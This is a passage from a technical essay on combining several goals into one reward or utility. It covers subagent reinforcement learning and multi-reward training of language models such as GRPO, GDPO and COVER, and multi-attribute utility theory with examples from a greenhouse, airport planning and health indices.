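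Suppose the Sarsa subagents in the example each start with an optimistic estimate of 10 for left. The agent goes left and collects the points for goal 1. Goal 2's subagent receives nothing and lowers its estimate. After enough visits, the total for left drops below 14 and the agent switches to right. If the agent had alternated between the goals in the second state, both estimates would have approached 5, for the same total of 10.

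Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for subagents that all see the full state. If each subagent updates towards its own value for the arbitrator's preferred next action, their updates add up to exactly the update that a single Q-learner would make from the total reward, so together they behave like one learner whose estimates are stored in parts.

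### An agent that never chooses

Overestimation can also stop an agent from pursuing any of its goals. Laroche and colleagues describe a state with three actions: achieve goal 1, achieve goal 2 or stay put. Achieving either goal ends the task. If each goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, achieving one scores 10. Staying put scores 0.9·10 + 0.9·10 = 18, because each Q-learning subagent's value is calculated as if its own goal will be achieved next. The scores are the same at every step, so the agent never moves. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*.

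The agent is stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between equally good food and drink. Breaking ties at random would save the ass but not the agent, which stays put because it rates that worthless option above both good ones.

A smaller discount factor γ can remove attractors. Laroche and colleagues prove that γ ≤ 1/(k − 1) is small enough for an agent with k actions if every move can be reversed and no reward is negative. For an agent that can move in four directions, this bound is 1/3. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away would keep less than 1/50,000 of its value.

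Goals with different discount factors cause a separate problem. For a fixed policy, the subagents' values still add up to the total value, but evaluating the policy the agent actually follows no longer leads to the best one. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow, so play always scores higher, whatever the subagents expect of later days. Sarsa subagents would therefore settle on playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans in the example.

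To play today and work from tomorrow as planned, the agent has to remember how much each goal's value has shrunk since it made the plan. After one day, the value of play has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and the value of work only from 0.3 to 0.27, so the agent switches to work. The extra number that Pitis adds for each goal can record this shrinkage.

### Why values do not split by variable

A subagent saves effort only if it can ignore most of the state. This may be impossible even if its reward depends on a single variable.

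Suppose the owner of the greenhouse gets 10 points for each day the plants are green and 1 point for each day the tank is full. The plants will be green tomorrow if the pump works tonight and the tank is full, but not otherwise. A working pump is therefore worth 10 points when the tank is full and nothing when it is empty. The reward is a sum of one term for the plants and one for the tank, with no term for the pump, but the value of a state includes a product of pump and tank.

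The owner's preferences contain no value interaction here, because the owner cares about the pump only as a means. The values still add up goal by goal, with one term for green plants and one for the tank. But the term for green plants depends on the pump and the tank together, and it cannot be written as a function of the pump plus a function of the tank. If a worn filter can break the pump, the term also depends on the filter.

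*Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 1999) argues that in many such problems the value function is still close to a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learner's task.) The paper's algorithm repeatedly looks one step further ahead and replaces the result with the closest sum of this kind. Koller and Parr's follow-up, *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000), explains that the exact value function generally depends on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward.

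The follow-up also shows how a close approximation can mislead an agent. The agent moves along four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and gets a reward on the two middle ones. One move in ten goes the wrong way. Koller and Parr approximate the values by a parabola instead of a sum over variables, but a sum carries the same risk. Under the policy of always moving right, the agent spends 89% of its time on square 3 and about 0.1% on square 0. A parabola fitted mainly to the squares the agent visits most often wrongly rates square 0 above square 1. The agent then switches to always moving left, and the mirror-image error makes it switch back. When the fit gives every square equal weight, the agent finds the best policy in two rounds.

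A subagent that evaluates the agent's actual policy must account for more variables, because the agent's next action depends on all its goals. If the subagent sees only its own part of the state, it cannot predict that action accurately. Laroche and colleagues therefore could not guarantee that such subagents' estimates would converge, though they could guarantee it for subagents that each assume they will be in control. A designer may have to choose between estimates that are easy to learn and estimates that add up correctly.

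### Pac-Man, fishing boats and pedestrians

Laroche and colleagues tested this choice on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The maze has 75 places where fruit can appear and two ghosts that move at random. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for each contact with a ghost. The full game has about 10^28 states, but a subagent for one fruit needs only the player's position, which has 76 possible values. A subagent for one ghost needs the positions of the player and that ghost.

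The average game contained 37.5 fruits, and deep-learning programs trained on the total reward stopped improving at about 20 points. Subagents that each assumed they would be in control did best with γ = 0.4 but very badly with γ = 0.9, as the theory of attractors predicts. Subagents that evaluated the agent's actual policy did almost as well with γ = 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the subagents that evaluated the actual policy did better than those that assumed control, even with noise of a hundred times the variance. With γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth only 0.0001 points, which is too small to detect in the noise, while with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.35.

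Members of the same group then worked on the full game of Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Many of the agent's value estimates were calculated as if Ms. Pac-Man would move at random after her next action. Under a random policy, the values of the separate rewards add up exactly to the value of the total reward. Because random moves do not depend on the other objects, each estimate also needs only a small part of the state. But the agent does not move at random after that action, so the sum is only a rough guide to the best action.

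| Average score | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The program's designers also gave it the positions of the objects and added terms that encouraged exploration. The positions explain little of the gain, since giving them to a standard program raised its score only from 2,168 to 2,423 points with a fixed start. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, the same network performed clearly better with separate rewards than with a single reward.

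With the plain sum, the score in Ms. Pac-Man climbed to about 10,000 points and then fell. As the program got better at estimating the danger from ghosts, the ghost terms increasingly outweighed the last few pellets, so Ms. Pac-Man kept away from the ghosts and did not finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that scored points to run from 0 to 1, and reducing the ghosts' multiplier to match. A pellet's weight then rises as the other pellets disappear, so the program no longer maximises a sum with fixed weights.

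Later designs moved towards evaluating one common policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) explains that the Hybrid Reward Architecture updates each estimate using the next action that is best for that estimate alone, while RD², a system from 2020, uses the action that is best for the sum. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also learns a separate value function for each part of the reward, and adds up the resulting changes to the policy.

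Another approach is to keep the inaccurate sum and learn what is missing. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, use

Q(s, a) ≈ Q1(s1, a) + ... + Qn(sn, a) + δ(s, a),

where each Qi comes from a small problem solved in isolation and δ is a neural network that sees the whole state. If the sum is already right, δ has nothing to learn.

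In the first test, a commissioner decides what share of the local fish each of ten boats may catch, to maximise the total catch over 100 seasons. Each boat has four possible shares, which gives 4^10, or about a million, combinations. A solution for a single boat ignores the effect of its catch on the stock that all ten share. Allowing every boat 30% in every season scored 12.47, and adding up the single-boat values scored only 12.62. With the correction, the score rose to 13.9. Ten networks trained from scratch on the full state and the total reward reached 13.7 with the same total experience.

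The second test was a car at a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, some hidden behind an obstacle. Bouton and colleagues trained a program to avoid one pedestrian, then took either the sum or the minimum of its values for all the pedestrians present. They compared the fastest policies that caused no collision in 1,000 simulations.

| Average time to cross, in seconds | Without correction | With correction |
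|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | 10.06 | 9.84 |
| Minimum of the values | 9.65 | 8.38 |
| One network trained on the whole problem | 10.70 | |

Here the separate rewards do not add up to the car's real reward. Each single-pedestrian value includes the point for reaching the other side, so with ten pedestrians the sum counts the same crossing ten times. The minimum counts it once and uses only the value for the pedestrian most at risk. But the minimum was slower without a correction than with one, because the pedestrian most at risk now may not be the most important one a second later.

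### Several rewards for a language model

Developers now train language models on several rewards at once, for example for correct, short and well-formatted answers. For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible response. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt and gives each one a score called an *advantage*:

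advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then calculate the advantage of the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that calculating advantages from the total reward loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now meets both criteria. GDPO calculates advantages for each reward separately and then adds them, which gives ±0.71 for totals of 0 and 1 but ±1.41 for totals of 0 and 2. It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts.

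Liu and colleagues found that models trained with GDPO did better than models trained with GRPO at using software tools, mathematics and programming. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO than with GRPO for one model and up to 2.3% higher for another, and more of their answers stayed within the length limit. With GRPO, the reward for correct mathematics began to fall after about 400 training steps.

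But separate normalisation also changes what the developer asked for. In the tool-use task, the reward for correctness runs from −3 to 3 and the reward for format is 0 or 1. Suppose a group has two responses, one fully correct but badly formatted and the other completely wrong but well formatted. Their totals are 3 and −2, so GRPO gives the correct response the higher advantage. GDPO with equal weights gives each response +0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, so both have an advantage of zero. Under GDPO, each weight applies to a reward measured relative to its spread within the group, and that spread changes from prompt to prompt.

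A simpler change is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1, which preserves the developer's original exchange rates. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, a model trained this way matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format, so the sum that best reflects the developer's wishes may not be the easiest to learn from.

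Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often pursues the easy one whatever its weight. They had more success when they gave the easy reward only if the harder one reached a threshold, for instance by rewarding a short answer only if it was correct. The total reward is then no longer a sum of separate terms, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct.

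Other researchers change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) observes that in a similar tool-use task, the correctness reward soon stops rising while the format reward is still changing, and it adjusts the weights to the stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards the model already earns reliably. Both use the weights to direct learning, so a low weight late in training does not mean the developer cares less about the goal.

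### When training for the total makes one goal worse

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining rewards for accurate, concise and clear answers to mathematics problems. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. On the similar Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy.

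They explain the loss with a formula. A small training step multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where s is the combined score and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average reward for goal m changes by approximately

η · Cov(rm, s),

where Cov, the *covariance*, is positive if responses with high scores also tend to do well on goal m. If it is negative, a step that raises the average score lowers the average for that goal.

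Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, and the developer gives 1 point for a right answer and 1.2 for a short one.

| Response | Points | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 1 | 50% |
| Short and wrong | 1.2 | 49% |
| Short and right | 2.2 | 1% |

A short, correct answer is best for both goals, so they do not ultimately conflict. But the model hardly ever gives one, and among its usual answers the wrong ones score higher. The covariance between accuracy and score is −0.044, so with exact updates accuracy first falls from 51% to about 45%. It then rises towards 100% as short, correct answers replace the others. Real training uses a limited number of sampled responses, and if none of them is both short and correct, the model learns to give short, wrong answers.

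Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On a standard set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with the plain sum, although COVER still ended 0.101 below its peak. On an easier set, where all the goals were already improving together, COVER ended at most 0.02 below the plain sum on any goal.

Many other methods use a separate gradient for each goal. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, and the gradient is (3, 0) for goal 1 and (−1, 1) for goal 2. The sum of the gradients is (2, 1). A small step in that direction improves goal 1 but worsens goal 2, with changes in the ratio +6 to −1. A step of the same length along (1, 2) improves both, in the ratio +3 to +1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted sums can miss such directions.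 Their method looks for these directions, and in tests on summarisation and safety with models from three families, it achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods.

If a developer wants to maximize the sum itself, the step along (2, 1) is still better, because it raises the total by 5 units and the other step raises it by 4. Avoiding conflict makes sense if the developer does not trust the weights or wants to protect one of the goals. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) protects accuracy and completeness by limiting updates for users' preferences to directions that interfere little with those two goals. *CoCoA* (2026), which trains models to adapt to cultural context, removes the conflicting parts of two goals' gradients and gives more protection to a goal that is further from its target.

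Lu and Jiang found that accuracy could suffer even when the gradients did not strongly conflict by the usual measures, so removing conflict between gradients may not be enough. In the example of the three answers, the model would also have to produce short, correct answers more often before it could learn to prefer them.

### Is one reward enough?

All these methods end up combining the goals into one direction of change. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have a single reward at all. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise one reward. They wrote that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals, and that even a simple reward could lead to general intelligence in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent that gets a point for every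 round pebble it collects might learn to make tools, study how pebbles form and persuade people to help.

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) reply that an agent should receive a vector, a list with a separate reward for each goal. They regard a single reward as a list with one entry. They also argue that weighted sums rule out some solutions. Suppose three plans give two goals rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With positive weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided plans always scores at least 5 and the balanced plan scores only 4, so no weights make the agent choose the balanced plan.

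This example is an argument against weighted sums, but not against scoring plans with a single number. An agent that scores each plan by its worse-served goal would give the balanced plan 4 and the others 0. Decision theory partly supports Silver's side, because any agent that maximises expected utility can rank its prospects by one number, however many goals it has. Harsanyi's theorem adds the condition under which that number is a weighted sum. But a utility for complete outcomes can't always be split into rewards that a learner collects step by step. To score a plan by its worse-served goal, the learner has to keep track of what each goal has gained so far. Skalse and Abate also proved that some rankings of policies do not correspond to any single reward function.

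Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument about agents whose goals change in importance. An agent that learns a separate value for each goal, rather than one total, can apply new weights to what it has already learned, but those values still describe its old policy. In the left-right example, suppose the agent used to choose goal 2 after going left, so that its separate values for left are 0 and 10. If goal 1 becomes three times as important, left scores 10 and right scores 3·7 + 7 = 28. The agent goes right, although going left and choosing goal 1 would now be worth 30. It cannot find this plan until it updates its values for left. Vamplew and colleagues therefore favour agents that learn a set of policies in advance, suited to different ways of valuing the goals.

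They also consider vector rewards safer. Designers make mistakes when they specify rewards, and they think it is easier to write down several goals than to design one number that captures everything. They propose that the agent prepare policies for many possible utility functions, carry out one of them, perhaps after asking a user, and explain its choice to an overseer, who can then change the goals. They note that Silver and colleagues' pebble collector closely resembles a thought experiment in which a machine sacrifices everything else to make paperclips. Using a list of rewards does not by itself prevent this, since the list may leave out something important and the agent can pursue it just as single-mindedly.

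## Goals whose values depend on one another

An agent that keeps a separate reward for each goal still has to combine them when it chooses. If the value of one goal depends on the level of another, a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one parameter will be wrong for some gambles, whatever the weights. The designer then needs either terms that depend on several parameters or a reason to think the sum is close enough.

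### Complements and substitutes

For two goals that an agent either achieves or misses, the *interaction term* is

U(both) − U(first only) − U(second only) + U(neither).

The interaction term between two goals is the amount the second goal adds when the agent has achieved the first, minus the amount it adds when the agent has not. The goals are complements if the term is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The term is always zero when utility is a sum of separate values for each goal. It is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8 for the two water pumps, and 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the earlier example of health and wealth.

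When the parameters vary by degree, the designer picks a low and a high level of each and applies the same formula to the four combinations. If U is smooth, the result for small changes has the same sign as the mixed derivative ∂²U/∂x1∂x2. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso note that economists have used this sign both to classify goods as complements or substitutes and to describe attitudes to risk.

The sign of the interaction is meaningful only if the utility scale measures the sizes of differences between outcomes. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the sign. But raising the pump utilities to the tenth power changes the interaction from −0.8 to about +0.3, even though the four outcomes keep their order. Someone who knows only how the owner ranks outcomes that are certain to happen therefore cannot tell whether the pumps are substitutes in this sense.

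### From utility independence to products

The simplest formulas with interactions assume utility independence, which means, for example, that the owner ranks gambles over the harvest the same way at every tank level. Keeney introduced the condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), which treats the sum as a special case.

Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in scale and an added constant. So if harvest is utility independent of water,

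U(x1, x2) = g(x2) + h(x2)·u1(x1)

where h(x2) is positive. With no harvest, u1 is 0, so g(x2) is the utility of a tank level on its own. Write this as k2·u2(x2), where k2 is the utility of a full tank with no harvest. With a full harvest, u1 is 1, and U equals g(x2) + h(x2). If water is also utility independent of the harvest, this total must follow the same curve u2, rising from k1 with an empty tank to 1 with a full one. It is therefore k1 + (1 − k1)·u2(x2). Subtracting g(x2) gives h(x2), and the result is the formula that already appeared for goals and resources:

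U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2.

The derivation assumes that the owner's ranking of gambles over each goal does not depend on the level of the other goal. This can hold for one goal and fail for the other. Suppose U = x2² + x1·x2, where x1 is the harvest in hundreds of kilograms, x2 is the water in hundreds of litres, and the tank always holds at least 100 litres. At any fixed tank level, U rises linearly with x1, so the owner ranks gambles over the harvest by their averages. But the ranking of gambles over water depends on the harvest. With no harvest, the owner prefers an even chance of 100 or 300 litres, which has an expected utility of 5, to a certain 220 litres, which has a utility of 4.84. With a harvest of 400 kilograms, the owner prefers the certain 220 litres, which now has a utility of 13.64, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 13.

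For three or more parameters, the formula follows from the conditions of utility and preferential independence in Keeney's theorem. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), in which he presented the result, points out that the number of assumptions equals the number of parameters. With harvest, water and energy, the analyst has three things to check, and none of them requires the owner to gamble on several parameters at once. If the conditions hold, U is either a sum or the *multiplicative form*

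1 + k·U = (1 + k·k1·u1) · (1 + k·k2·u2) · ... · (1 + k·kn·un).

Each weight ki is the utility of having parameter i at its best and all the others at their worst. The extra constant k needs no further question. When every parameter is at its best, U and every ui equal 1, so k must solve

1 + k = (1 + k·k1) · (1 + k·k2) · ... · (1 + k·kn).

As Keeney explains, k is positive if the weights add up to less than 1 and lies between −1 and 0 if they add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the utility function is the weighted sum of the utilities of the individual goals.

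With two parameters, the equation for k has the solution k = (1 − k1 − k2)/(k1·k2). Suppose an owner gives weights of 0.4 to a full harvest alone and 0.4 to a full tank alone. Then k = 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, the product term has the coefficient 1.25·0.4·0.4 = 0.2, and

U = 0.4·u1 + 0.4·u2 + 0.2·u1·u2.

The two goals are complements, since a full tank adds 0.4 without a harvest and 0.6 with a full one. If both weights are 0.7, k = −0.4/0.49, or about −0.82, and

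U = 0.7·u1 + 0.7·u2 − 0.4·u1·u2.

Now a full tank adds 0.7 without a harvest and only 0.3 with one.

With three parameters, the designer usually finds k by trial and error or with a short program. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for harvest, water and energy give k of about 0.42. Multiplying out the brackets then gives the coefficients for the products of harvest and water (0.063), harvest and energy (0.021), water and energy (0.013) and all three (0.003). These coefficients and the three weights add up to 1.

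### Interaction or attitude to risk

A multiplicative utility function can also come from an agent whose values do add up. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum, so certain outcomes still have an additive value function V. In the example with weights of 0.7, each goal contributes 0.85 to V, whether or not the agent has achieved the other. Utility is a curved function of the total:

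U = (1 − e^(−V))/0.82.

The first goal raises U by 0.7 and the second by 0.3 because the curve flattens as V grows.

We can say that this agent's goals are substitutes, or that they contribute independently to a total about which it dislikes risk. Both descriptions lead to the same U, so we can't decide between them from the agent's choices alone. The second suggests another way to build U. *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) describes a procedure in which the analyst first assesses a value function without mentioning risk, then finds the increasing function that turns value into utility. Fischer thinks a sum suits most choices without risk, but that many risky choices need something else.

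### Gambles on both goals or on one

Interactions matter most when an action affects how the goals succeed or fail together. The table compares three prospects that all score 0.5 under an equally weighted sum. "Half success" means a partial utility of 0.5.

| Prospect | Utility with weights of 0.4 | Utility with weights of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of both goals or neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
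| Half success on both goals for certain | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of the first goal only or the second only | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is always half the interaction term. The agent with complements would rather achieve both goals or neither, while the agent with substitutes wants to be sure of achieving one. The agent with substitutes would even rather gamble on which goal it achieves than half succeed at both.

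In *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, Richard (1975) defined this second attitude as a kind of risk aversion that can arise only when utility depends on several parameters. Economists now often call it *correlation aversion*, because the agent dislikes good levels of one parameter coinciding with good levels of the other, and bad with bad. Richard considered three separable forms of utility function and showed that only the "negative multiplicative form", where k is negative, has this property, which a sum never has.

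Correlation aversion is different from aversion to risk on a single goal. An agent whose utility is √x1 + √x2 avoids fair gambles on either parameter but doesn't care whether the two vary together. The agent in the example with weights of 0.7 does care about correlation if its partial utilities are linear, even though, with one parameter fixed, it is indifferent between a gamble on the other and the gamble's average.

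Fischer compares two gambles. The first gives equal chances of $5,000 plus a new Volvo or $10 plus a rusty hubcap. The second gives equal chances of $5,000 plus the hubcap or $10 plus the Volvo. In a casual survey, he found that most people preferred the second gamble, which is certain to bring something valuable. This is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that some ordinary preferences cannot be represented as a sum over goals.

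A multiplicative utility also limits a shortcut that planners use. In the tomato delivery, the planner discarded a route that was worse for both the goal and the resources. This is still safe with a multiplicative utility when outcomes are certain, but it requires another condition when they are uncertain. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) shows this with an agent whose utility is the product of two partial utilities.

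| Outcome | First partial utility | Second partial utility | Product | Probability under plan A | Probability under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second goal only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A third of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Plan A has an expected utility of 1/2 for each goal, and plan B has 5/12. But plan A never achieves anything on both goals at once, so its expected overall utility is 0, while plan B's is 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that if utility is a sum, a plan that is at least as good as another for every goal is also at least as good overall. The same holds for products if the parameters vary independently under both plans. They usually don't vary independently in a greenhouse, where one dry week affects both the harvest and the tank.

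### A constant for every group of goals

The multiplicative form gets all its interactions from the single number k, so the interaction between every pair of goals has the same sign. That is too restrictive for a traveller who regards a flight and a train ticket as substitutes but a flight and a hotel room as complements.

If each parameter is utility independent of all the others, but larger groups need not be, the utility function has the *multilinear form*. For three parameters it is

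U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k3·u3 + k12·u1·u2 + k13·u1·u3 + k23·u2·u3 + k123·u1·u2·u3.

The interaction constants can now have different signs. With n parameters, there is one constant for every nonempty group of parameters, or 2^n − 1 in total. Since the constants add up to 1, the last one follows from the others. The table shows how many constants an analyst has to obtain from the owner, in addition to the partial utilities.

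| Parameters | Sum | Multiplicative form | Multilinear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 62 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 254 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1,022 |

The multiplicative form requires only one more answer than a sum from the person whose preferences are being measured, however many parameters there are. The number of answers required by the multilinear form grows quickly as parameters are added, and soon exceeds what people are willing to give. Keeney considers only the sum and the multiplicative form practical when there are four or more parameters. A designer who knows that only a few groups of parameters interact can reduce the number of answers the multilinear form requires by setting the constants for the other groups to zero.

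Symmetry is another way to reduce the number. *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Liesiö and Vilkkumaa, 2021) studies organisations that choose a set of projects with uncertain results. Analysts usually add up the utilities of the projects. One health authority's list included a prevention programme with an expected utility of 0.62 and two smaller programmes, one for dementia (0.31) and one for preventing strokes (0.32). Adding the utilities makes the large programme worth almost as much as the two small ones together, however likely each is to fail, and so gives no credit for spreading the risk.

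Liesiö and Vilkkumaa replace the sum with a multilinear function that treats projects with equal results as interchangeable. Each interaction constant then depends only on how many projects are in a group, so the number of constants grows in proportion to the number of projects. This suits a portfolio better than a greenhouse, whose owner has no reason to treat harvest and battery charge as interchangeable.

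### When utility independence fails

Under mutual utility independence, two goals cannot be complements at low levels and substitutes at high ones. For any two levels of each goal, the interaction is the same constant multiplied by the two changes in partial utility, so its sign never varies.

Suppose the greenhouse has two heating circuits with two heaters each, and it stays warm if any two of the four heaters work. Let U be 1 if it stays warm and 0 otherwise. One working heater on each circuit gives U = 1, while one on either circuit alone gives U = 0, so the interaction is +1. But two working heaters on either circuit are enough by themselves, so two more on the other circuit add nothing, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. No formula made from a single partial utility for each circuit can produce interactions of both signs.

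Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, argues that the values of a clean environment and a high level of consumption also depend on one another. When consumption is high, people tolerate the first losses of environmental quality fairly well, but utility drops quickly as conditions approach the worst level. When consumption is low, utility falls steadily as environmental quality declines. The two utility curves have different shapes, so people's attitudes to environmental gambles depend on their consumption. This account is plausible but not based on measurement. An analyst could test it by asking people about the same environmental gamble at two consumption levels.

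Tamura's remedy is to use several curves for one parameter. In the simplest version, the analyst assesses the environmental curve at the lowest and highest levels of consumption, and treats the curve at any level c between them as a mixture:

u(e | c) = (1 − λ(c))·u(e | lowest c) + λ(c)·u(e | highest c).

If the two curves are identical, this reduces to utility independence. Otherwise the analyst needs more curves, but each question still involves gambles over only one parameter.

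Sometimes even preferential independence fails. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It is the product of four factors, for the thickness of the bread, the peanut butter and the jelly, and for the ratio of peanut butter to jelly. Each factor is greatest at an ideal level and falls to zero at twice that level. With the ideal amount of jelly, the best thickness of peanut butter is its ideal thickness. With half as much jelly, the best thickness is about 0.61 of the ideal, and the ideal thickness makes the sandwich worthless because the ratio is twice its ideal. The multiplicative form in peanut butter and jelly cannot represent this function because the ratio factor depends on both fillings.

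### Pilots, an airport and health

Analysts have used these forms in real assessments, and a few studies checked the results against separate judgments. *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations* (Yntema and Klem, 1965) reports an early one, with 20 Air Force pilots. The situations varied in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and remaining fuel (15 to 250 gallons). Yntema and Klem call their method "interpolation between corners". With three parameters, there are eight corners, the combinations in which each parameter is at its worst or best. The analyst obtains the worth of each corner and uses the partial utilities to fill in the rest, which gives the multilinear form.

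Yntema and Klem found that the likely accuracy of a computer using the functions depended on how far apart the computed worths of the two situations were and on how strongly the parameters conflicted, as when one situation had better visibility but much less fuel. They suggested that the computer should hand doubtful decisions back to the pilot. The functions' agreement with the pilots' choices supports the procedure as a whole, but measuring how much the interaction terms contributed would require a comparison with the best sum for the same pilots.

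In a larger decision, the Mexican Ministry of Public Works had to recommend in 1971 how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney (1973) reports an analysis with six parameters: cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and social disruption from construction. The analysts estimated probabilities for the effects of each strategy over time and assessed a utility function for the Director of Airports. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* uses the case to illustrate its theorem.

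A second model covered less tangible matters, including political effects, prestige and the ability to change plans later. Keeney writes that the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendation to the president, though its influence on the final decision was unclear. The study is good evidence that officials can answer the questions and use the results, but little evidence that the function was accurate, because there was no independent measurement to compare it with.

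The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a measure from health economics, describes a person's health by vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. A multiplicative formula turns each state into one number, with death at 0 and perfect health at 1. Researchers use the index to compare treatments and estimate quality-adjusted life years.

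*Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) derived the original formula from a random sample of people aged 16 or over in Hamilton, Ontario. One survey supplied the scores used to build the formula, and a second supplied those used to test it. Respondents rated health states on a drawing of a thermometer and compared them with gambles. For 73 states, the intraclass correlation between the formula's results and the directly measured utilities was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. Differences in either the level or the order of the values lower this correlation.

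Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the work in five Japanese cities, with 774 people in the survey for the formula and 263 in the other. Their formula is

U = 1.003·(b1·b2·...·b8) − 0.003

where each b is 1 if that aspect of health is unimpaired and smaller if it is not. The worst level of vision has a b of 0.42, and the worst level of hearing 0.54.

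Someone with the worst vision and no other problem therefore scores 0.42, and someone with only the worst hearing scores 0.54. With both problems the score is 0.22. Losing vision costs 0.58 in the first case but only 0.31 for a person who already has the worst hearing. The interaction term is 1 − 0.42 − 0.54 + 0.22, or about 0.27 before rounding, so good vision and good hearing are complements. (Noto and colleagues fitted the formula to *disutility*, which is 1 minus utility, and report a constant of −0.998. Reversing the scale reverses the sign of the interaction.)

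A sum fits such answers poorly. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for perfect health, the respondents' average answers imply that having a single aspect at its worst lowers the score by between 0.46 and 0.63. The losses for all eight aspects add up to 4.5, so subtracting them from 1 would give the worst state a score of −3.5 instead of 0. For a sum to match both ends of the scale, the losses must average 0.125, which greatly understates the harm of having one severe problem.

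The Japanese formula agreed less closely with direct measurements than the Canadian one did. Over 53 states, its intraclass correlation with them was 0.742 (95% confidence interval 0.592 to 0.843). Part of the disagreement may come from the way Noto and colleagues converted thermometer ratings into gamble utilities, using curves they fitted to only three states. Both formulas also describe averages over many people, and an average may fit the multiplicative form well even if many individuals do not.

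Unlike Richard's agent, an agent that maximised the formula would prefer impairments to be correlated. An even chance of perfect health or of the worst vision and hearing together has an expected utility of 0.61, while an even chance of the worst vision alone or the worst hearing alone has 0.48. A health service that maximised the formula would therefore risk severe combined impairment for the chance of leaving a patient with neither impairment. Whether it should is an ethical question that the fit cannot settle, but a designer who adopts the formula is choosing to accept that risk.

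### How much a sum loses

Even when a sum is false, it may be good enough. With two parameters we can work out how wrong it gets. For the agent with weights of 0.7, the closest sum is

0.1 + 0.5·u1 + 0.5·u2.

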